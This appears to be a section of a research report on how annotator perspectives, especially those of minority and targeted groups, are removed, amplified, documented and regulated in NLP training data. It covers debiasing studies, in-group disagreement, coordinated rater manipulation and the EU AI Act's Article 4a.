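Vitsakis and colleagues contrast removal with amplification, and for amplification they cite Gaci, Benatallah and colleagues (2023). That paper, *Targeting the Source*, describes a way to reduce stereotypes in a model by editing its training data. The method first detects stereotypes the model has learned, using the probabilities it gives to sentences, its attention weights (which control how strongly it connects words) or the lists of numbers that represent words. For example, a model might give "are good at math"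 a higher probability as a description of one group than of another. The method then finds training texts that express the same stereotypes and either removes them or augments them with further text.

Gaci and colleagues tested this on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, recognising whether a text is positive or negative, and answering questions. They report that it reduced bias more than existing techniques.

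The method looks for stereotypes in texts rather than annotators' views. It could remove a sentence that insults a marginalised group without giving that group any say in what counts as an insult. One of its two treatments is also a form of removal. The method is related to the claim by Vitsakis and colleagues but is not an example of it, and the same is true of the two papers they cite for the harmful use. Jury learning and *ModelCitizens* are closer to what Vitsakis and colleagues describe.

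Editing stereotypes out of the data may also improve a model less than it appears to. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, removed 13,452 sentences with gender stereotypes from a text collection. To balance mentions of men and women, they added about 80,000 copies of other sentences with the gendered words swapped. For example, a sentence about an engineer and "his" work might be copied with "her" in place of "his". A language model checked that each copy made sense. These additions reduced the imbalance by 63%.

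Religion was much harder, because a sentence rarely mentions a religion unless it matters to the meaning. In a manually checked sample, simple word-swapping handled only 6% of sentences correctly. The more careful version got 46% right but made so few changes that the imbalance fell by only 7%.

Görge and colleagues then continued training three language models on the gender-balanced text. They also trained copies on the unedited text, a comparison that many earlier studies had left out. The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B.

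| Test | Ideal score | Before further training | After unedited text | After debiased text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias | 0 | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.55 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.5 | 0.641 | 0.603 | 0.625 |
| BBQ | 0 | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.077 |
| HONEST | 0 | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.121 |

The model trained on debiased text scored better than the original model on all four tests, but the model trained on unedited text scored better still on three of them. Much of the improvement therefore came from further training on this kind of text, whether or not it was debiased. Görge and colleagues suggest that there may have been too little new data to override stereotypes from pretraining. They also note that different bias tests often give conflicting results.

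A simpler test, in which the model completed sentences about people's jobs, did show an effect. After training on the debiased text, Llama's strong tendency to describe people in stereotypically male jobs as men almost disappeared. But it described people in stereotypically female jobs as women more often than before. Görge and colleagues had added swapped sentences only about women, so the model learned to mention women more often in general. Adding text about one group can therefore weaken one stereotype while strengthening another.

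### Adding a community's own language

A developer can also add text in which members of a group speak for themselves. The queer slang dataset *SLAyiNG* contains 3,405 sentences that use more than 500 terms from over 20 communities. The researchers collected the terms from glossaries and searched film subtitles, podcasts and Reddit for examples. Most of the nearly 198,000 sentences they found were irrelevant, because words such as "mother" and "read" also have ordinary meanings. A language model sorted them first, and the researchers then checked 5,973 of the remaining sentences by hand.

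Volunteers from queer communities checked about 12% of the data and mostly agreed with the main annotator about what a term meant and whether a sentence was harmful. Their agreement is useful evidence that the labels are sound, but one researcher labelled nearly all the sentences, so the community's role was mainly to check the dataset rather than create it.

The researchers judged all the public sentences harmless, so they are a good test for toxicity filters. The classifier used for Dolma labelled 7.8% of them toxic, and a version of HateBERT labelled 31.2% toxic. Some of the flagged sentences contained reclaimed slurs, but others contained phrases such as "throw shade", which comes from drag culture and has roots in Black and Latine communities.

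The dataset also shows why reducing stereotypes about a group isn't the same as serving it. Among 25 language models, each trained on a different mix of text, those that showed less bias against queer people tended to be worse at predicting queer slang. The correlation is weak (−0.34, with a margin of error that includes zero), but it has a plausible explanation. Text that mentions queer people often comes from outsiders, some of them hostile, so a model trained on little of it may learn fewer stereotypes but also less slang.

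Sentences by queer speakers might help with both problems. When the researchers trained a small language model further on *SLAyiNG*, it became better at predicting the slang, and its bias score improved for every queer community they tested. But they compared it only with the original model, and Görge and colleagues found that further training on unedited text can also improve bias scores. Training a second copy on the same amount of ordinary Reddit posts, subtitles and podcasts would show how much of the improvement came from the slang.

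## Whose perspective is amplified, and what can go wrong?

Before a developer can amplify a group, someone has to choose the group and find out what its members think. Both steps are harder in practice than in the worked example, where group G has one view, knows something the others don't and has no hidden motives.

### Members of a group disagree

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women to judge posts containing slurs that some members of these communities have reclaimed. Six annotators judged 100 posts with the n-word, six judged 100 with the f-word, and nine judged 100 with the b-word. Each annotator belonged to a community that has reclaimed the slur they judged. They answered up to seven questions about each post, including whether a moderation system should report it as hate speech.

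The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is how often two annotators give the same post different answers. Dₑ is how often two answers picked at random from the whole dataset differ. Alpha has the same scale as Cohen's kappa, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. In the worked example, two randomly chosen annotators disagree on 9.3% of comments and two random answers differ 26.9% of the time, so alpha is 0.65 for all ten people, compared with 1 within G.

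| | n-word | f-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Overall alpha | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Is the slur derogatory here? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Report the post if its author is in the group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report the post if its author is outside the group? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

These figures are very low. If half of all answers to a yes-or-no question are "yes", an alpha of 0.2 means that two people agree 60% of the time, compared with 50% if they answered by tossing coins.

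A study this small can't show how much Black people or women in general disagree. Six annotators make 15 pairs, and each person belongs to five of them, so one unusual annotator could change the result a lot. The researchers recruited through organisations for people who work in AI, such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, and they don't claim that their findings generalise. Some disagreement also came from the task. The annotators had no training and weren't told anything about who wrote the posts, and a few posts used the f-word to mean a cigarette or the b-word to mean a dog.

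Alpha can also be low when people mostly agree. If six people each report 95% of the posts but leave different ones unreported, any two of them agree on about 90% of the posts, yet alpha is close to 0. The alpha of −0.06 therefore does not necessarily mean that the annotators were deeply divided.

The study shows that a developer can't assume a handful of in-group annotators will agree, even when they have similar jobs and education. People can also disagree about who belongs to the group. One interviewee, who is trans, did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging more to cisgender gay men.

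However, outsiders disagree just as much. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 20 annotators were asked whether they personally found each of 200 tweets hateful. Their agreement was 0.20 on Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure. The texts differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that low agreement is no reason to trust a general pool of annotators over an in-group one.

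A divided group can also differ, on average, from the systems that moderate it. Chance and colleagues compared the share of annotators who would report each n-word post with the score from Perspective, the toxicity classifier. When the annotators assumed that the author was Black, the two figures differed by 0.42 on average. When they assumed that the author was not, the gap was only 0.14. Perspective's scores therefore fit the annotators' judgement of outsiders much better than their judgement of Black authors. (This treats each score as the probability that a post is an attack, which may not be quite right.)

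The best reply to the objection is to model disagreement within groups as well as between them. Gupta and colleagues trained one version of their model on a single merged label per group and another on every member's own label. Keeping the separate labels raised the F1 score over all predictions from 0.61 to 0.64. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig and colleagues predicted how much the ratings of a targeted group's members would vary, and reduced the average error in the predicted variance from 1.69 to 1.22. They suggest that moderators take particular care with texts on which members of the targeted group disagree.

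That information is lost if the system then reduces the group to one verdict. If four of six Black annotators want a post removed and the developer gives the group a weight of 1, the other two are outvoted, because the system still takes a majority vote within the group.

### A minority may not be marginalised

The minority voices that Vitsakis and colleagues describe were mostly right-leaning, including a second largely Republican cluster in the global warming data. One sentence in the news data reported that at least 25 transgender or gender-nonconforming people had been killed in a year, and the cluster that was 51% right-leaning labelled it as biased. Amplifying that cluster could teach a model to treat reports of violence against a marginalised group as biased.

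The contrast with the majority may be weaker than the paper suggests. According to its text, a left-leaning cluster did not consider the same sentence biased, but its table of examples marks the sentence as biased in that cluster too.

The reason to amplify a cluster has to come from a view about what a fair panel looks like, together with facts about society, and not just from finding the cluster. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) distinguishes several such views. In its example, 40% of a population belongs to ethnic group A, which has long held most positions of power. Groups B, C and D each make up 20%, and D is marginalised. One panel is 60% A, 20% B and 20% C. Another is 20% B, 20% C and 60% D.

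| View of diversity | What it asks for | More diverse panel |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Equal shares for all groups | Neither: both have shares of 60%, 20%, 20% and 0% |
| Representative | Shares that match the population | The one without D, which is closer to the population |
| Normic | A departure from the dominant group, often towards marginalised ones | The one without A |

(On the representative view, the paper names the panel without A, but the arithmetic favours the other one.)

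The three views imply different mixes of news annotators. Equal shares for left, centre and right would raise the right's share from 27% to 33%. Matching the population could raise or lower that share, depending on which population the developer chooses. The normic view offers no obvious reason to favour right-leaning Americans, but it supports recruiting transgender annotators to judge sentences about transgender people.

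A developer can still have a good reason to amplify a minority that isn't marginalised. When the task is to detect political bias, right-leaning readers may notice a slant that a mostly left-leaning pool misses. Clustering can also reveal a pattern of judgement that nobody thought to look for, but finding out who shares it and why depends on what the dataset records. Vitsakis and colleagues worked with annotators' politics, age and education, so they could not have recognised a cluster of transgender annotators if there was one.

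### Hostile and organised minorities

A minority view can also be malicious. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* warns that a coordinated minority could exploit its method, but it does not test how serious the risk is.

The closest evidence comes from Community Notes, the system X uses to add corrections to misleading posts. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's. An algorithm publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so a large one-sided group can't get a note published by numbers alone. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Some of the simulated raters deliberately marked down notes they recognised as helpful.

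The algorithm has a filter that removes raters who often disagree with its final decisions. The filter worked while bad raters were few, but failed once they made up about 12% of all raters and always misbehaved. By then they had shifted the consensus that the filter used to judge everyone. No helpful note was published after that point, even though the bad raters had acted independently. Annotator filtering has the same weakness, because a score based on agreement with others can't detect a hostile group that is large enough to change what the others appear to think.

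*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations on real X data that a few coordinated ratings could raise as many as 10.7% of lower-quality notes above the publication threshold. X has since deployed mitigations.

These are simulations, and they concern published notes rather than training data. Truong and colleagues cite reports that real contributors have marked notes down for political reasons, which is evidence of a motive but not of an organised campaign. The concern about coordinated annotators therefore rests on an analogy with published notes.

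The analogy is also imperfect because Community Notes volunteers choose what to rate, whereas a team that pays annotators can assign comments at random. Suppose five of 100 annotators are colluding and each comment is randomly assigned to three people. The chance that at least two of the three are colluding is about 0.6%. If annotators choose their own comments, the five can form a majority on any comment they choose.

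Amplification weakens the protection of random assignment. Suppose the same five conspirators falsely claim to belong to a marginalised group, making them five of the team's only 20 annotators listed as members, and three of those 20 are chosen at random to label each comment about the group. The conspirators would then have a majority on 14% of these comments. False claims of membership are a realistic concern, since many Mechanical Turk workers in Huang and colleagues' survey said demographic questions lead them to answer untruthfully.

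Giving annotators the same items more than once doesn't expose a coordinated group, because people following an agreed plan can label consistently. Asking for reasons is more promising, because other people can check an explanation but not a "toxic" label on its own. Ignoring minority views altogether is a poor defence, because it harms sincere dissenters and a coordinated group can still win a vote among few annotators.

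### Predictions in place of people

Jury learning and group weights both use predicted opinions, which cost less than collecting real ones. A company could rely on a model of transgender people's views and stop asking transgender people. Fleisig and colleagues warn against this kind of tokenism, and against treating a group as though all its members thought alike. They say predictions are no substitute for recruiting enough people from minority groups.

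Their results give a practical reason for the warning. The model's average error in predicting a person's rating was 0.69 on a five-point scale, but above 1.24 for transgender annotators, liberals and people with doctorates. It was below 0.66 for non-binary people and conservatives, so accuracy did not simply follow social power.

A more direct way to simulate a group is to tell a language model to answer as one of its members. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, tested this with 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age or disability. They asked four language models nine open-ended questions and compared the answers with those of 3,200 people. Some participants answered as themselves, while others imitated a group they did not belong to.

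On several questions, the models' answers were more like outsiders' imitations of a group than the group's own answers. GPT-4's answer to a question about immigration, written as someone with impaired vision, mentioned not being able to see images of crowds at the border. When the question was what life is like for members of the group, the models' answers for people with impaired vision were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. The figure was 16 of 24 for non-binary people and 23 of 24 for white people, so the problem was not limited to marginalised groups.

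Wang and colleagues give two explanations. Web text rarely records who wrote it, so when a page mentions an identity, the author may well not share it. Training also rewards a model for the likeliest answer, which hides variety within a group. Giving the model a name associated with a group instead of the group's label helped with the first problem, and making its output more random helped with the second, but neither change fully solved its problem.

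This evidence is weaker for annotation than it first appears. Three of the nine questions were annotation tasks, including judging whether messages were toxic, and on these the models did not misrepresent groups. The researchers attribute this to identity making little difference to the answers. The models also date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

The first explanation also does not apply directly to the systems that Gordon, Gupta and Fleisig built with their colleagues. Those systems learned from answers linked to the annotators who gave them, and Wang and colleagues explicitly make no claims about models trained on text linked to its authors' identities. Their second concern still applies whenever a system predicts a single opinion for a whole group.

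Predictions are most defensible when they help a team decide whom to ask. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using them to find comments on which a community's view is likely to differ, then collecting more answers from that community or letting its members decide. This also spares people from reading large amounts of abuse about themselves, a case where Wang and colleagues accept that simulation may be justified. It works only if the model can detect the disagreement, so the team also needs to ask people about some randomly chosen comments.

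### Should some perspectives count for more?

There are two main arguments for giving a targeted group extra weight, and they support different conclusions.

The first argument is based on standpoint theory, which comes from feminist philosophy and holds that people's social position affects what they can know, and that marginalised people may understand some things better as a result. Gupta and colleagues, drawing on Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, apply this to the relationship between an annotator and a text. Their example is Black and Latinx doctors in the United States, who have historically been more likely to work in Black and Latinx communities and may therefore know more about how illnesses present there. This argument supports giving G extra weight only for comments about G.

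The second argument is that members of a targeted group should help decide whether a text is harmful because they would be the most affected. Fleisig and colleagues give this reason alongside the group's relevant experience. Someone can have a strong claim to be heard about a risk they face even if they are no better than anyone else at judging it.

Disagreement within a group weakens the argument from knowledge more than the argument from stakes. If six Black annotators can't agree on whether to report a post, either some of them are wrong or the question has no single right answer. Either way, being Black does not by itself settle the question. The argument from stakes still holds, because all six would have to live with the decision.

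But the people who write the posts also have a stake. Gupta and colleagues point out that mistakes can harm authors, through unfair moderation, as well as the communities that a post targets. With a reclaimed slur, the author and the people the word was meant to hurt may belong to the same group. The argument from stakes then gives weight to both sides, and neither argument determines whether a group's weight should be 0.5, 0.7 or 1.

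The alternative is to count every person equally. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga link representative panels to the ideal of representative democracy. They add that these panels have a practical advantage when the evidence on a question is strong, because giving every category an equal share can then exaggerate unfounded outlying views. This is a reason not to boost a small cluster on global warming just because it is small. Counting people equally also removes the need to sort them into groups or guess whom a comment is about.

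Giving every annotator an equal vote treats the people the team recruited as if they were everyone whose opinion should count. If the pool is mostly white and young, equal votes reproduce that imbalance. Even in a perfectly representative pool, people who will never hear a particular insult can outvote those who hear it every day. Equal votes make the most sense when no one has special knowledge or much more to lose than anyone else.

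### Leaving the choice to a written rule

A team can also avoid ranking annotators by writing down what counts as hateful and telling everyone to apply that rule. Röttger and colleagues call this prescriptive annotation. Descriptive annotation instead asks people for their own views. Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups and had each group label the same 200 tweets.

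| Instructions | Average agreement between two annotators | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, while the short definition removed none. A platform that has to treat similar posts alike therefore has a strong reason to write detailed rules. Röttger and colleagues add that people can criticise a written rule because it shows what the dataset's makers meant by "hateful". A majority vote among anonymous annotators is much harder to criticise in this way.

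High agreement shows that annotators followed the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is good. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a rule may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in writing it. Rules also have gaps that annotators fill with their own judgement. Even the 300 pages of guidance that Facebook gave its moderators, according to a 2021 leak, could not have covered every post.

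In the worked example, a rule that listed the coded phrase as an insult would lead all ten annotators to mark the 20 contested comments as toxic, without group weights. But the people writing the rule have to know about the phrase first. If they don't, and they tell G's members to set their own views aside, the annotators will agree almost perfectly and the labels will contain no trace of what G could have told them. A team that wants consistent labels would do better to collect personal views on a sample of comments and ask the dissenters for their reasons before writing the rule.

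## What have researchers committed to, and would it prevent misuse?

Researchers who build methods for finding minority perspectives have mostly responded to the risk of misuse by asking others to be careful. Their requests concern developers' intentions and choices, but ordinary filtering and voting remove minority views even when nobody intends it.

### What the authors ask for

Vitsakis and colleagues ask anyone who uses their clustering method to be open about the intended use and to follow existing ethical guidance. They cite five works for that guidance without singling out any requirement. In one, Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers who study bias to explain why a system's behaviour is harmful, in what ways and to whom. Another covers the treatment of crowd workers, two list sources of bias, and the last describes how to build ethics into product development. A developer who deleted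 a cluster to raise a test score could follow much of this advice, but would be uncomfortable explaining whom the deletion harms.

Besides warning about weighting out dissenting annotators, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues raise a privacy problem. Each head of their model captures one person's preferences and biases, so they want developers to consider the size of the annotator pool before using the method. Privacy matters most for hate speech, where annotators may not want their answers traced to them. They give no minimum pool size, and their own hate-speech model had 18 annotators.

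Fleisig and colleagues ask developers not to use predicted opinions instead of recruiting diverse annotators. Gupta and colleagues call for privacy safeguards, informed consent where it applies, restrictions on discriminatory profiling, and transparency about group weights.

Outsiders can learn more or less about the weights depending on what the developer publishes. For the comment that G would judge toxic with a probability of 0.9 and everyone else with a probability of 0.2, a platform might publish both predictions and a final score of 0.41. Anyone could then calculate that G's weight is (0.41 − 0.2) / 0.7, or 0.3. If the platform reveals only that the comment stayed up, G's weight could be anything from 0 to 0.43.

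### Documenting who did the labelling

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a standard description of its contents and the people behind it. A data statement explains why the makers chose the texts, which language variety they use, and who wrote or spoke them. It also gives the annotators' age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training. Papers that reuse the dataset would include a summary of 60–100 words.

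A data statement should reveal a toxicity filter, because the entry on how texts were chosen also covers any later selection among them. But none of the proposed entries covers how many annotators a team removed or how it combined their answers. A team could remove the three members of G, accurately describe the other seven annotators, and still fill in every entry.

CrowdWorkSheets, a later set of questions for teams that use crowd workers, comes closer to covering this. Its questions are about how a team defined the task, selected annotators, chose a platform, analysed the answers, and released and maintained the data. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021) similarly ask dataset makers to document how they recruited and selected annotators and decided who would label what.

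Kaffee and colleagues (2023) propose a dual-use checklist that conferences could add to the ethics forms authors already complete. Because a conference can reject a paper, the checklist could have more force than advice in another paper's ethics section. The checklist would not affect a company that trains a model and publishes nothing.

### Releasing the answers themselves

Documentation relies on the team's own account, but if the team publishes the annotators' answers, other people can check them. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe four levels of detail at which teams release labels. In the worked example, each level reveals the following.

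| What the team releases | What an outsider sees on the 20 contested comments |
|---|---|
| Gold labels only | "Not toxic" every time |
| The share of annotators who chose each label | 30% chose "toxic" every time |
| Each person's answers, under an arbitrary number | The same three people dissent every time |
| Each person's answers and demographic group | The three dissenters all belong to G |

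Releasing only gold labels was the most common practice when they wrote. They urge teams to release each annotator's answers, preferably anonymously, and to include demographic information when they can do so responsibly.

In their own analysis, they compared the answers of 1,481 people who had judged whether texts were positive or negative with the majority's answers. About a third of these annotators had very low agreement with the majority (a kappa below 0.3). The average kappa was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. That gap is small compared with the variation within each group, and the published test implies 2,390 observations, which is hard to reconcile with 1,481 annotators. Still, nobody could have looked for the gap if the dataset had contained only gold labels.

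Published answers reveal a removal on their own only if they include the removed answers. If a team deletes G and publishes the rest, an outsider sees seven people in perfect agreement. The outsider would notice the gap if the documentation mentioned ten annotators and 100 comments, because the file would contain 700 answers instead of 1,000. A team that wanted to hide the deletion could report seven annotators.

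### The risk to annotators

Data detailed enough to show that minority perspectives were removed can also identify individual annotators. The dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed included one non-binary annotator, two Middle Eastern annotators and four who were Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. Each annotator gave 40 answers on average. Anyone with the data who knew that a non-binary acquaintance took part could find that person's answers, even without names.

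Combining several traits makes most people unique. The offensiveness ratings that Fleisig and colleagues used came without annotator identifiers, but more than 91% of the distinct combinations of demographic and survey answers belonged to only one person, so they could use the combinations as identifiers. Learning someone's name would still require outside knowledge. But anyone with the data can assemble one person's judgements on race, religion and sexuality, which could endanger that person in a country that persecutes their group.

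Leaving out demographics does not always prevent this. Suppose a data statement mentions that three of the ten annotators belong to G, and the team publishes everyone's answers under arbitrary numbers. If only annotators 2, 5 and 9 object to 20 coded insults aimed at G, a reader can guess that they are the three members of G. If a trained model has one head per annotator, anyone with a copy can also run annotator 7's head on new posts to estimate that person's views on subjects they never labelled.

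Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues recommend that each annotator label enough items for systematic differences to show. This helps researchers study dissent, but it also creates a fuller profile of each annotator, which can increase the risk to that person. They also recommend releasing answers only in anonymised form and with appropriate consent.

Bender and Friedman also suggest asking annotators for permission, and publishing ranges instead of exact values where privacy requires it. Asking permission is fairer to annotators, but those with the most to fear may be the most likely to refuse, which would leave their group under-represented. Broader categories can hide a small group. The "other" category in the global warming survey probably made the people in it harder to identify, but it also prevented Vitsakis and colleagues from finding their perspectives.

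A compromise is to publish only each group's average agreement with the gold labels. In the worked example, this would be 80% for G and 100% for everyone else. Users would learn that the gold labels leave out some of G's views, but not which comments its members objected to. However, nobody could retrain a model on G's answers, and the method works badly for a group of one, because the average is then that person's own score.

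### What the EU's rules cover

The requests above are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act is binding. Since July 2026, it has allowed more developers to use sensitive data to look for bias. EU law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, political opinions and health.

The original Act let providers of high-risk AI systems process such data to detect and correct bias. (A provider develops a system and puts it on the market, while a deployer uses one.) The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. It sets these conditions:

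- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough for the purpose.
- The developer limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The developer deletes the data after correcting the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
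- The developer records why the processing was strictly necessary.

The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be "necessary". In January 2026, the EU's data-protection bodies recommended keeping the test strict, according to the National Law Review. Lawmakers kept "strictly necessary" in the final text, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains.

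For systems that are not high-risk, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A company checking whether its toxicity filter treats Black annotators' judgements as errors could plausibly meet this test, but one that wants to amplify right-leaning newsreaders would find it harder.

Article 4a's conditions protect annotators, but they conflict with the researchers' requests for openness. A company that relies on the article to process data about its annotators' race can't publish that data alongside their answers or give it to an outside auditor, because no other party may have access. It must also eventually delete the data, after which nobody can repeat the analysis. Explicit consent is a separate legal ground under the EU's general data-protection law, so a team could still ask annotators to agree to publication.

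Article 4a does not forbid removing a minority perspective. For systems that are not high-risk, it "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems have a duty to detect, prevent and correct certain biases, but the European Union postponed this duty to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but not ordinary content moderation.

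Much of the research also falls outside the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows exemptions for systems built solely for scientific research and for most development work before a product reaches the market. Most open-source systems are exempt too, unless they are high-risk. Other EU laws, including those on data protection, still apply to development work.

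The rules on sensitive data also affect amplification more than removal, because usually only amplification requires a developer to know who belongs to a group. Annotators' answers might reveal political opinions and so count as sensitive too, but a developer who deletes them early has less sensitive data to protect.

The law may change again. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that EU governments agreed a negotiating position in October 2026 on a separate proposal that would make it easier to use personal data for AI training.

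### Would any of this stop removal?

| Commitment | Whom does it bind? | Who can check it? | Does it stop deliberate removal? | Does it stop accidental removal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the intended use | Nobody | Readers, if the user publishes | No | No, because nobody intends it |
| Do not weight dissenters out | Nobody | People who can see the weights | No | Only if it prompts the developer to check |
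| Use predictions to support recruitment | Nobody | People who know whom the team recruited | No | Partly, but new annotators can still lose the vote |
| Disclose group weights | Nobody | Anyone with the group predictions and final scores | No, but it can expose it | Only when the weights are the cause |
| Document the dataset | Authors, if a conference or journal requires it | Readers, who mostly have to trust it | No | Partly, if it covers removed annotators |
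| Release every annotator's answers | Dataset makers, if a conference or journal requires it | Anyone with the data | No, and it can make removal easier | No, but others can recover the lost views |
| Article 4a | Developers who rely on it | Regulators | No | No, but it permits a search for bias |
| Bias duties for high-risk systems | Their providers, from December 2027 at the earliest | Regulators | Only if the removal causes a bias that the duty covers | Only if the removal causes a bias that the duty covers |

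None of the voluntary commitments would stop a developer who wanted to remove a minority's views. At most, they could make removal embarrassing, and only for a developer who expects readers to object. Zhang and colleagues reduced the influence of minority preferences on an image generator and openly described this as an improvement, which would fully satisfy a request to be open about intended use.

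Publishing each annotator's answers could help someone who wants to remove a group. If the file also records each annotator's group, deleting one group's answers takes one line of code. But the original file would still exist, so other people could compare the two versions and train a model on the full one.

Accidental removal is easier to prevent, because the developer has no reason to hide it. A conference could require authors to report how many annotators they recruited, how many they removed and why, and how often each sufficiently large group agreed with the gold labels. A team that had filtered out G by mistake would have to look at those numbers before submitting. The team would not have to publish anyone's answers, but it would need to know which annotators belong to which group.

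### Do researchers follow their own advice?

Gupta and colleagues state that their experiments gave all the weight to the group a text was about, and they explain why they chose this weighting. They also disclose that they left out three racial groups (Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander) because there were too few examples. Readers can therefore see whose views the model lacks, but disclosure does not restore those views.

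Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues described the misuse, but they also suggested something close to it, which was to keep only the "top-performing" heads. A warning in an ethics section is therefore unlikely to prevent other researchers from misusing annotation data this way by accident.

Evidence about other researchers is indirect, because no study appears to have checked whether people who use these clustering or weighting methods disclose what they use them for. Surveys cited by Bender and Friedman found that between 33% and 81% of papers at two conferences, in 2009 and 2015, did not name the language they studied. Kunilovskaya and colleagues' more recent review also found large gaps in what papers report about annotation. Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people who work on language technology and found that most were concerned about dual use but took limited action.
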